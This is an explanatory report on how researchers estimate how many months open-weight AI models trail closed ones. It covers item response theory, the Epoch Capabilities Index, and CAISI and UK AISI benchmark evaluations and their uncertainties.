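# Measuring how many months open AI models lag behind closed ones

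## What a lag in months means and how it is calculated

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) anyone can download and run. A closed model is one that people can use only through services run or licensed by its developer. The best closed models have usually been ahead, and researchers often express the gap as a lag in months, meaning how long ago the best closed models were about as good as today's best open ones. Estimates of the lag differ. On 1 May 2026 CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated that a new open-weight model was about eight months behind the frontier. Four weeks later the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January.

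The open/closed distinction applies to models, and only loosely to companies. OpenAI, known mostly for closed models, released gpt-oss-120b with open weights in August 2025. Alibaba publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models but sells Qwen3-Max only as a service. Epoch AI's database also separates open weights that anyone may use freely from those with restricted or non-commercial licences. This report counts both as open-weight, since anyone can download them.

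### Two distances on one chart

Every estimate starts from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of marking them, such as the 489 real software problems in CAISI's version of SWE-Bench Verified. A model's score is typically the percentage of tasks it gets right. On a chart of scores against release dates, a group's frontier is the best score any of its models has reached so far. It stays flat until a better model comes out, then rises. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) applies the same idea by country, and calls a model "frontier" only if it beats every earlier model from that country's developers.

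Most new open models do not raise the open frontier. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), an analysis of scores from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, tracks 324 open models and finds that 23 of them raised it. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 148.2 in late January 2026. GLM-5, from its rival Z.ai, came out two weeks later and was a strong model, but it scored 146.6 and so left the open frontier unchanged.

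The vertical distance between the closed-model line and the open-model line on a given date is the score gap, in points. The horizontal distance between them at a given level of capability is the lag, in months.

A made-up example shows the difference between the lag and the score gap. Suppose closed models score 50 on 1 January, 60 on 1 May and 70 on 1 September. An open model scores 58 on 1 August, and no earlier open model had reached 50. On a chart of scores over time, the lag on 1 August is the horizontal distance from the open model's point back to the closed line. That line jumps from 50 to 60 on 1 May, passing 58, so the lag is three months. The score gap is the vertical distance from the same point up to the closed line, which is at 60 on 1 August, so the gap is 2 points.

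A month later, on 1 September, the lag is four months and the score gap is 12 points, although the open model has not changed. The table continues the example to 1 November, when a second open model comes out with a score of 65.

| Date | Closed frontier | Open frontier | Lag | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 August | 60 | 58 | 3 months | 2 points |
| 1 September | 70 | 58 | 4 months | 12 points |
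| 31 October | 70 | 58 | almost 6 months | 12 points |
| 1 November | 70 | 65 | 2 months | 5 points |

The lag grows by one day every day until a better open model appears, and then it drops. A new closed model doesn't change the lag on the day it is released. The score gap changes only when either side releases a better model. Someone who reports only the score gap would therefore see 1 September as a severe setback for open models, even though the lag barely changed that day.

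The lag therefore also depends on the day it is measured. The model that scored 58 is three months behind on the day it comes out, and about four and a half months behind on average over the three months in which it is the best open model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* measures the lag on release days. Epoch AI's estimate of May 2026 averages it over every day from 1 January to 28 May. Other things being equal, the daily average is longer because it includes the days between open releases, when the lag grows.

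Real data can also show a short lag alongside a wide score gap. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* listed GLM-5.2, then the best open model, at 51 points on the Artificial Analysis index. That matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The 3.4-month lag is correct, but it measures how long open models took to match GPT-5.4 and leaves out the 9-point gap to Claude Fable 5.

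### Three ways to get a number

Published estimates use three kinds of method. Matching finds the closed model whose results are most similar to the open model's and counts the months between their releases. Threshold timing sets a series of scores in advance, such as every five points, and measures how long after the first closed model the first open model reached each score. Frontier comparison combines many benchmarks into one index, plots the open and closed frontiers over time, and measures the horizontal distance between them.

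In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measured the lag by matching an open model with an earlier closed model that performed about as well. On 70 short hacking tasks, the open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, so the lag on those tasks was four months.

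Even on the toy data above, which has only four data points and no measurement error, the three families give lags ranging from three months to five. Matching pairs the open model's 58 with the closed model's 60 and gives three months. Threshold timing gives three months at the 55-point threshold, which a closed model first passed on 1 May, and seven months at the 50-point threshold, which a closed model reached on 1 January, for an average of five. Frontier comparison gives three months on release day if the frontier is drawn in steps. CAISI also fits straight trend lines through its frontier models, and a straight line through the three closed scores reaches 58 in early April, which makes the lag nearly four months.

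### One scale for models that took different tests

Matching and threshold timing can work with one benchmark at a time, but frontier comparison needs a composite index. Building one is hard because hardly anyone runs every model on every benchmark. Old models were never run on the new benchmarks, and evaluators see little point in running new models on the old ones, where they would all score near the maximum. Averaging the available scores would be misleading, since 40% on a hard benchmark may be more impressive than 80% on an easy one.

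The usual remedy is item response theory (IRT), a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. CAISI treats the models as students and the benchmark tasks as exam questions. In its simplest form, the one-parameter or Rasch model, the theory is a single equation:

p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the probability that a model solves a task, θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty solves the task half the time. It succeeds 73% of the time if its ability is one unit above the difficulty, 88% if it is two units above, and 27% if it is one unit below. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success (the chance of solving the task divided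 by the chance of failing) by about 2.7, whatever the task.

Evaluators don't observe a model's ability (θ) or a question's difficulty (δ) directly. They have a grid of results, and a computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that fit it best. Evaluators can then compare models that took different tests, as long as something links the tests.

Suppose model A took only test X, model B took only test Y, and model C took both, and that all the tasks within a test are equally hard. C solves 88% of X and 50% of Y. This puts C's ability two units above the difficulty of X and level with the difficulty of Y, so Y is two units harder than X. A solved 73% of X, which puts it one unit above X. B solved 27% of Y, which puts it one unit below Y and therefore also one unit above X. A and B are equally able, even though they scored 73% and 27% and had no tasks in common.

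Without C, the calculation fails, because B's 27% could come from a strong model on a very hard test or a weak model on an ordinary one, and there would be no way to tell which from the data.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the version behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the composite score that Epoch AI uses for its lag estimates. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, roughly a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They excluded models with results on three or fewer benchmarks so that the remaining models would link the benchmarks. Their equation uses whole-benchmark scores and gives each benchmark its own slope, because scores rise faster with capability on some benchmarks than on others. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty still scores 50%.

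The resulting scale has no natural zero, because adding five to every ability and every difficulty leaves the equation's predictions unchanged. Each publisher therefore chooses its own scale. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older and easier benchmark, to zero, and Epoch AI rescales the result for its public index. CAISI sets its scale so that a 400-point increase in ability multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. In CAISI's evaluation of May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the open-weight model under test, scored 800. If the statistical model holds, GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek has a 50% chance of solving.

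A gap in points is usable, but 460 CAISI points can't be compared with 8 ECI points, and I suspect few readers have a feel for either. Months look like a common unit, which probably explains much of their popularity. But the IRT fit doesn't use dates. A lag is calculated afterwards, by plotting the estimated abilities against release dates and measuring the horizontal distance between open and closed models, so it includes every error in the ability estimates plus any error from reading the chart.

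The ability estimates have errors. The Rasch equation assumes that one number describes each model, so a model with higher ability should be more likely to succeed at every task. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out that some tasks can systematically favour certain models, and adds a term to the equation to capture this. Ho and colleagues saw the same pattern in their prediction errors. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the index predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding test, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Overall, their predictions were decent on benchmarks with plenty of scores, so the single number is useful, but it doesn't show a model's particular strengths.

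Difficulty also has to be estimated from few models. A school exam may have many thousands of test-takers, while CAISI's fit of May 2026 used 35 models. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that difficulty estimates from tens or hundreds of models can be much less precise than those from large human samples. Ho and colleagues found the problem worst for the newest and hardest benchmarks, where few models have yet scored well. These benchmarks matter a good deal for the lag because the leading closed models outscore the rest on them.

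### Who uses the number

Cyber defenders want to use the lag to forecast when open models will match the capabilities of today's closed ones. The developer of a closed model can monitor its users, block some requests and withdraw the model. Once a model's weights are public, anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. UK AISI therefore treats the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed systems to find and fix weaknesses before the same capability is available without those controls. A report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page in October 2026 describes an example of the threat. The open-weight GLM-5.3 took Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users and turned them into working one-click attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

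A lag in months measures how long ago closed models first reached the level that open models have now matched. It does not measure how long open models will take to match today's best closed model. UK AISI cautions that its figures do not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

Governments also use the lag to judge how rival countries are doing. When CAISI evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, it found that the model trailed the leading US models but still took the release as evidence of growing depth in China's AI sector. CAISI's charts accordingly compare American models with Chinese ones, which overlaps heavily with comparing closed models with open ones but isn't the same. Timing matters to governments as well. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)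 appeared in July, while Moonshot was still preparing to publish the weights and could in principle have withheld them.

If a closed model from several months ago would have been good enough for a buyer's task, an open model may do it for less. In the industry newsletter article *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and multi-step tasks that had built Anthropic's revenue. At list prices, UK AISI calculated a cost of $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro on cyber tasks that both models solved every time. The saving depends heavily on the comparison. CAISI found the same DeepSeek model anywhere from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive than GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap closed model of similar ability, depending on the benchmark.

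## The view that open models are three to four months behind

Most of the evidence for a short lag comes from Epoch AI, which put the average lag at 3.5 months in October 2025 and at four months in May 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, an independent chart that uses a different index, shows that recent leading open models came out 2 to 3.5 months after closed models with the same score.

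The argument for these figures is mostly that composite scores are more reliable than single benchmarks. Developers can tune a model to one benchmark, and one benchmark may happen to suit one company's models. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks also tend to saturate within one to three years, after which the leading models all score near the maximum and the test can no longer separate them. The ECI draws on nearly 40 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, so harder tests can replace easier ones as those saturate, and an unusual result on one test should matter less.

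Outsiders can also check the result, because Epoch AI publishes the model scores behind its lag estimates and Ho and colleagues released the code that fits the index. A critic who suspects contamination (test questions or answers in a model's training data) can remove the suspect benchmark, refit the index and see whether the lag changes. Only the evaluating organisation can run this check when the test is secret.

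### How Epoch AI calculates a model's score

In full, the equation that Ho and colleagues use for whole benchmarks is:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the benchmark's slope, and σ is the same logistic function as before. The slope depends on how much the tasks in a benchmark vary in difficulty. If the tasks are about equally hard, the slope is steep, and a small gain in capability takes a model from failing nearly everything to solving nearly everything. If the benchmark mixes easy tasks with hard ones, scores rise slowly. A model one unit above a benchmark's difficulty scores 62% if the slope is 0.5, 73% if it is 1 and 88% if it is 2.

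A computer fits the equation in a few seconds. It starts with every capability and difficulty at zero and every slope at one, then adjusts them all to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values.

A benchmark's difficulty affects how much its scores rise as models improve. Ho and colleagues estimate GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65. WinoGrande, the easy benchmark they use as their zero point, has a difficulty of zero and a slope of one, so the equation predicts scores of 83% and 93%. Nearly two and a half years of progress at OpenAI therefore adds ten percentage points. On a benchmark with the same slope but a difficulty of 2, the equation predicts 40% and 66%, a gain of 26 points.

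The scale needs two fixed points because both its zero and its unit are arbitrary. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope changes none of the predictions. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 for the public index. Ho and colleagues estimate capabilities of 1.81 for the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2.51 for OpenAI's o3 and 2.65 for GPT-5. That puts o3 five-sixths of the way from Sonnet to GPT-5, or at about 146.7 on the public scale. Epoch AI's May 2026 table lists it at 147.3.

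Different anchors would change the score gap in points but not the lag in months, because rescaling a chart's vertical axis doesn't change its horizontal distances. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, 5 points corresponded to about a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, a research organisation, when the index launched. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. If this rule of thumb still holds, a model 8 points behind has a time horizon about a third as long as the leader's.

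### How uncertain the scores are

In the table behind the October 2025 estimate, Epoch AI gives GPT-5 a score of 150.0 on the medium reasoning setting and 148.5 on the high setting, which allows longer reasoning. The extra reasoning is unlikely to have made GPT-5 worse, so a difference of a point or two between models probably means little.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the public index as a combination of item response theory and Bayesian modelling, which produces a range of plausible values for each score as part of the fit. For the lag estimate of May 2026, Epoch AI used bootstrap resampling instead. A computer builds a new dataset by drawing at random from the existing benchmark scores, putting each score back after drawing it. Some scores are drawn two or three times, and over a third aren't drawn at all. The computer refits the whole index to the new dataset, then repeats the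 process many times. If a model's position depends on a couple of unusually high results, its score will vary widely between refits.

The resulting intervals are wide. Kimi K2.6, the top-scoring open model in the May 2026 table, has an ECI of 151.6, with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3. GPT-5.5 has an ECI of 158.2, with an interval from 155.4 to 165.8. Both intervals extend about three points below the estimate and nearly eight above it, which suggests that the two scores share much of their error. A resample that raises one score will often raise the other, so the data may separate the models even though their intervals overlap. Epoch AI therefore compares the two models within each resample, which cancels the shared error.

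Bootstrap resampling measures only the uncertainty that comes from having a limited set of scores. It can't detect an error that affects all the scores in the same direction. If open models' results on public tests are all slightly inflated, they will be inflated in every resample too.

### How much protection a composite gives

Suppose a model scores 50% on each of ten equally hard benchmarks with a slope of one, and its developer then tunes it to one of them until it scores 80% there. Judged by that benchmark alone, the model's capability would appear to rise by 1.4 units, more than the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. But the index fits all ten scores, and their average rises only from 50% to 53%, so its estimate of the model's capability rises by 0.12 units if the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes stay fixed.

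That is a large reduction, but 0.12 units still matters when the lag is only a few months. Ho and colleagues estimate that the frontier advances by about 0.55 units a year, so 0.12 units is between two and three months of progress. Assuming ten benchmarks is also generous, because the models in their data have about seven scores on average. The index is harder to distort than a single test, but not by as much as the number of benchmarks suggests. A developer who tuned the model to all ten tests would get the full 1.4 units.

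The composite predicts METR's time horizons better than most single benchmarks do. Ho and colleagues took the models for which METR had measured a time horizon, used about 60% of them to fit a line from estimated capability to the logarithm of the time horizon, and tested the line on the rest. It explained 85% of the variation. The same method explained 75% with GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and a median of 62% across the 18 benchmarks with enough data. SWE-Bench Verified and LiveBench predicted worse than guessing the average would have. FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, reached 97%, but it had only about ten models in common with METR's data, and a high figure is easy to get by chance with so few.

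This is decent evidence that the ECI tracks general capability, but weaker evidence about the lag, because an index could rank GPT-4, o1 and GPT-5 correctly and still score every open model a few points too high. Google DeepMind, which makes the closed Gemini models, funded the work and employs two of the five authors. The code is public, so others can at least look for any effect this had on the results.

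### From a year to three and a half months

Epoch AI's earliest estimate was much longer. In 2024 TIME covered an Epoch AI report that put the best open models about a year behind. TIME's example was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which came out in July 2024 and matched the first version of GPT-4 about 16 months after GPT-4's release. In early 2025 Epoch AI compared open and closed models on individual benchmarks and reported the gap in percentage points. OpenAI's o1 led Phi-4, then the best downloadable model, by 20 points on GPQA Diamond and by 29 on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems.

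The October 2025 estimate was the first overall lag estimate to use the ECI. Epoch AI plotted the open and closed frontiers from January 2023, measured the horizontal distance between them at each ECI level where it could, and averaged the results. To allow for noise, it counted an open model as having caught up if the difference in scores was not statistically significant. For instance, DeepSeek-V2 counted as having caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, although it scored 125 and GPT-4 scored 126.

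The average lag was 3.5 months, which Epoch AI rounded to "around 3" in its headline. The 90% interval ran from 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average score gap was 7 points, about the difference between o3 and GPT-5, with an interval from 0 to 14. The lag varied a lot over the period. For example, Llama 3.1 405B roughly matched the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

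The same Llama model matched GPT-4 about 16 months after GPT-4 came out, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about one month after that model came out. The two lags differ so much because the closed frontier had moved so little. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months later, scored 130. Open developers needed over a year to reach 126, and by then the next four points were within reach. Measuring the lag at GPT-4's level therefore gives more than a year, while averaging over all levels gives a much shorter lag. Part of the fall in Epoch AI's estimate between 2024 and 2025 comes from the change of method, not from open models catching up.

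### The estimate of May 2026

For its next estimate Epoch AI worked day by day. For each of the 148 days from 1 January to 28 May 2026, the calculation went like this:

1. Find the open model with the highest ECI among those already out.
2. Compare it, in every bootstrap resample, with each model that had led the overall frontier up to then.
3. Count the open model as having plausibly caught up with an earlier leader if it scores higher in at least 5% of the resamples.
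4. Find the most recent date on which the leader was a model that the open one had caught up with. The time since that date is the day's lag.

Averaging the 148 lags gives the final figure.

In a made-up example, three closed models, A, B and C, lead in turn, with B taking over on 1 October and C on 1 January. On 1 April the best open model outscores A in 600 of 1,000 resamples, B in 80 and C in 20. The cut-off is 50, so the open model counts as having caught up with B but not with C. B led until 1 January, so the lag is three months. The open model is probably worse than B, since it loses 92% of the comparisons, but the data don't rule out that they are equal.

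The average came to four months. The average score gap was 8 points, with a 90% interval from 7 to 11. Epoch AI's published scores show how the score gap moved as each side released models:

| Date | New model | Best closed score | Best open score | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January | Kimi K2.5 (open) | 154.2 | 148.2 | 6.0 |
| 5 March | GPT-5.4 Pro (closed) | 157.7 | 148.2 | 9.5 |
| 20 April | Kimi K2.6 (open) | 157.7 | 151.6 | 6.1 |
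| 23 April | GPT-5.5 Pro (closed) | 159.4 | 151.6 | 7.8 |

Kimi K2.6 cut the gap by more than a third, and OpenAI reversed half of that reduction three days later. Such quick changes are a good reason to average the gap over time.

Epoch AI compares the 8 points to the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took eight and a half months to cover that distance, twice the estimated lag. Some of the discrepancy comes from the generous 5% rule, since the lag rises to six months if the open model's own estimate has to be higher than the closed model's.

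Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap as widening slightly since October 2025, but the evidence for that is thin. The new estimate of four months is well inside the earlier estimate's interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, and the earlier estimate averaged over levels of capability while the later one averaged over days. The scores had also changed as new benchmark results came in. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, rose from 134.8 in the October table to 140.6 in the May one, a revision nearly as large as the average score gap between open and closed models.

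Epoch AI gives two reasons why four months may be too short. Open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because open developers tune harder to the public tests. The index also covers only models with enough public results, so it can miss the best closed models, which leading developers sometimes hold back. Both problems are serious, and averaging over more public tests doesn't fix them.

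Missing scores can also make the lag look too long. In October 2025, Epoch AI warned that the gap then probably looked larger than it was, because gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax-M2 did not yet have enough results for a score. In the May 2026 table, DeepSeek V4 Pro has no ECI score. If it was better than Kimi K2.6, the true lag in the last five weeks of the period was shorter than estimated.

### The same question on a different index

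*How far behind is open-source AI?* uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and a simpler rule than Epoch AI's, with no allowance for noise. For each model that set a new high score among open models, it counts the time between that model's release and the release of the first closed model to score at least as high.

The shortest lag on the chart is 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which matched Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind. The longest is 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3, which came out in December 2024 and matched Claude 3 Opus from that March. On this chart, open models have closed most of the gap in a year and a half.

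The chart comes with a warning about its early points. It applies version 4.1 of the index to models of every date, and that version consists of tests hard enough for the models of 2026. Models from 2023 get very low scores on them, and the order of models near the bottom is mostly noise. The chart omits Solar Mini, from early 2024, because the index implausibly ranked it above Mixtral 8×7B, Llama 2 70B and Qwen-72B, all stronger models of the time. Removing it by hand was reasonable, but the data now depend partly on someone's judgement of which models were good. The ECI is less affected by noise among early models because it keeps the older, easier benchmarks, on which the models of 2023 got informative scores.

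Repeating the exercise with ECI scores gives a noticeably different curve. The difference is clearest for DeepSeek V3, which has the longest lag on the chart's original index. Epoch AI gives it an ECI score of 132.3 in the October 2025 table, well above Claude 3 Opus at 126.8 and also above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which led the closed models until o1-mini came out in September 2024. By the chart's own rule, DeepSeek V3 was therefore about three and a half months behind, an ordinary lag on the ECI.

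For recent models, the ECI gives a longer lag than the Artificial Analysis chart. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 in January 2026, and the first closed model with a higher score in Epoch AI's May table is GPT-5, from August 2025. That is a lag of nearly six months, compared with 2 to 3.5 months for recent open leaders on the chart. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but they are enough to cast doubt on the chart's steep fall from ten months to about three, because the lag rises when the same rule is applied to ECI scores.

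They also weaken the apparent agreement between the two short estimates. Epoch AI gets four months by accepting statistical ties and averaging over every day, while the chart's similar number comes from rejecting ties and counting only release days. Under the chart's rule, the ECI would show recent open models noticeably further behind than the Artificial Analysis index does.

Extrapolating from such a chart is even riskier. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026), a company blog post, extends a line of best fit until the lag reaches zero on the date in its title. The post treats this as a joke, then repeats the analysis on 18 Artificial Analysis benchmarks because a single measure is incomplete. The newsletter Interconnects makes the broader complaint that the Artificial Analysis index combines too many error bars and weaknesses into one score.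 The same complaint applies to the ECI, although Epoch AI publishes an interval for each model.

Neither overall estimate covers the newest open models. The Artificial Analysis chart uses data from 17 June 2026, before Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 came out, and Epoch AI's list of its work on open models includes no new overall ECI lag through October 2026, only two narrower results. On a version of the index built for hacking skills, GLM-5.3, the top open model, matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. On a visual reasoning test that uses 60 photos of IKEA furniture under assembly, open models were about seven months behind. Each result covers one kind of skill, so neither replaces the four-month average, but both lags are well above it. Either open models are weaker in these areas than in general, or the lag has grown since May.

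## The view that open models are eight months or more behind

Epoch AI estimates a four-month lag but warns that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers haven't seen. People who argue for a longer lag treat that warning as the main point. What matters to people who adopt a model, or worry about one, is how it handles tasks its developer could not prepare for, rather than how it answers published test questions. The main estimates put open models about eight months or more behind on such tasks.

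Preparation can be accidental, through contamination, or deliberate, as when a developer runs a public benchmark repeatedly during training and keeps the changes that raise its score. Both kinds can also raise closed models' scores, so preparation shortens the measured lag only if open models benefit more. Suppose the closed frontier on some test rises by two points a month, and the best open model is really eight months behind. The measured lag falls to four months if preparation adds eight points to the open model's score and nothing to the closed models' scores, but stays at eight months if it adds eight points to every model's score.

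Most of the evidence that open models gain more from preparation comes from CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro and a 2026 study that measured the lag separately on public and private benchmarks.

### How CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro

The Chinese developer DeepSeek released V4 Pro in late April 2026. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, closed models that were then about two months old. On the Artificial Analysis chart, the lag was 2.2 months. But CAISI found that V4 Pro performed like GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, in August 2025.

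CAISI committed in advance to nine benchmarks in five domains, so it could not drop one because V4 Pro had done well on it. CAISI describes two of them as held out and uncontaminated. One is PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private. The model must rewrite a working command-line program in another programming language, and hidden tests are then run on the result. The other is the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. A few outside parties may have seen some of the puzzles in that part.

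CAISI gave the five domains equal weight, and within each domain it gave the benchmarks equal weight. For the nine tests on the list, that works out as follows:

| Domain | Benchmarks | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 1/5 |
| Software engineering | PortBench (held out), SWE-Bench Verified | 1/10 |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience, GPQA Diamond | 1/10 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (held out) | 1/5 |
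| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025, PUMaC 2024, SMT 2025 | 1/15 |

The shares are approximate. CAISI's full fit used 16 benchmarks, and the others are apparently mostly older tests that help place older models on the same scale. CAISI's short description doesn't explain how the weights account for tests that a model never took.

CAISI's weighting of the tests probably lengthens the estimated lag. Half the weight goes to three of the nine tests, ARC-AGI-2, PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond (a set of 285 hard hacking challenges), and CAISI names these as tests on which V4 Pro does worse than the leading American models. Still, counting every test equally would be hard to defend, because a third of the total would then go to three school mathematics contests on which all four models in CAISI's results scored 90% or more. The hacking score is a weaker part of the estimate than the weighting, because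 CAISI had V4 Pro's results for only some of the 285 challenges and used the statistical fit to estimate the rest.

CAISI also tried to test the models under equal conditions. On tasks that take many steps, it ran every model in the same simple agent program, which lets a model reason, use a tool, read the result and continue. It limited each attempt to one million "weighted tokens" (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write) on PortBench and the hacking challenges, and to 500,000 on SWE-Bench Verified.

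The weighting is needed because an agent rereads its whole history at every step, and rereading is much cheaper than writing. Under the formula in CAISI's later assessment of GLM-5.2, each token the model writes counts as 1, each distinct token it reads counts as 0.23, and every token it reads, repeats included, adds another 0.02. An agent that writes 200,000 tokens, reads 400,000 distinct ones and rereads them until its total input reaches 20 million has used 200,000 + 92,000 + 400,000 = 692,000 weighted tokens. It would still be within its token budget on PortBench but would have used it up on SWE-Bench Verified.

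Giving models the same token budget limits their attempts to the same length, but it doesn't make the attempts equal in price. V4 Pro is cheap to run, so a buyer with a fixed amount of money could give it longer or repeated attempts, which might narrow the gap on some tasks.

CAISI ran V4 Pro on cloud servers it controlled, using DeepSeek's recommended settings and maximum reasoning. Anyone can host an open model, and some hosts do it badly. A faulty setup would make the model look worse than it is and the lag look longer. To check its own setup, CAISI reran GPQA Diamond and reproduced DeepSeek's published score.

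### Where the eight months come from

CAISI's combined scores, with the chances they imply under its statistical model, are:

| Model | Score and 95% margin | Chance of solving a task that V4 Pro solves half the time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1,260 ± 28 | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 999 ± 27 | 76% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 ± 28 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 ± 46 | 43% |

V4 Pro is about level with Opus 4.6 in DeepSeek's figures but 199 points lower on CAISI's scale. The two models' margins of error on that scale combine to about 39 points if the errors are independent, so sampling error can't explain the 199-point gap. It could explain the 51-point gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini, since their margins combine to about 54 points.

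Sampling error is also small when converted to months. If GPT-5's score is about 800, as its match with V4 Pro implies, closed models gained about 200 points in the six months from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6. At that pace, an error of 28 points is less than a month. The eight-month estimate also doesn't depend entirely on one pair of models, because CAISI's chart shows the American frontier roughly eight months ahead of the Chinese one in general. But the error margins don't account for whether these are the right tests, and the disagreement with DeepSeek is mostly about which tests to use.

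CAISI's successful rerun of GPQA Diamond supports this, since it suggests that DeepSeek reported its results accurately. So does a comparison with older results. When CAISI evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, it also published scores for GPT-5. V4 Pro beats those GPT-5 scores by three to eleven points on all four tests that the two evaluations share. Unless CAISI's settings changed a lot in between, V4 Pro must do worse than GPT-5 on other tests in the suite for the two to match overall.

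CAISI singles out three tests, none of which appears in DeepSeek's report. Two are held out, which supports the argument about preparation. The third, a set of hacking challenges, is public. Developers have little reason to tune for a test they don't report, so the hacking result still fits the argument. But it also fits a simpler explanation, that open models may be worse at long tasks with tools, whether or not the questions are secret.

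The Kimi K2 Thinking results show the same mixture. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, the model scored 89.3% and GPT-5 scored 89.8%. On one of the mathematics contests, it scored slightly higher than GPT-5. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, it scored 40% and GPT-5 scored 73.5%. Cybench is public, so secrecy can't explain that difference. To separate the two explanations, an evaluator would need public and private versions of the same kind of task, which CAISI's suite doesn't include.

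CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek's models, in September 2025, had already found larger differences on practical tasks. It used 19 benchmarks and reported the gap in tasks solved rather than months. The gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

CAISI, which published these results, has an interest in them. It belongs to the US Commerce Department, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, an announcement from its parent institute, NIST, quotes the commerce secretary as declaring that "American AI dominates." Fixing the benchmark list in advance guards against picking tests after the fact, though the list itself could still favor American models. But CAISI also called V4 Pro the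 most capable Chinese model it had evaluated and found it cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, which an agency trying to belittle the model would not choose to report.

### The same clock on public and private tests

CAISI's evaluation combines public and private tests in one score, so it can't show how much the lag depends on whether the tests are private. An independent study from 2026 analyzes eight private and nine public benchmarks separately, taking almost all its scores from Epoch AI's collection. The private group includes FrontierMath, METR's time horizons, SimpleBench (a set of trick reasoning questions) and WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems). The public group includes GPQA Diamond, several mathematics tests and Terminal-Bench, which tests models on tasks done in a computer's command line.

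The study uses threshold timing, with a threshold every five percentage points on most benchmarks. The lag at each threshold is the time between the first closed model reaching it and the first open model doing so. For instance, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds when it came out on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek's R1 passed some of the same ones on 20 January 2025, a lag of about 4.3 months at each. If the same two models determine the lag at several thresholds on one benchmark, the authors count the pair once.

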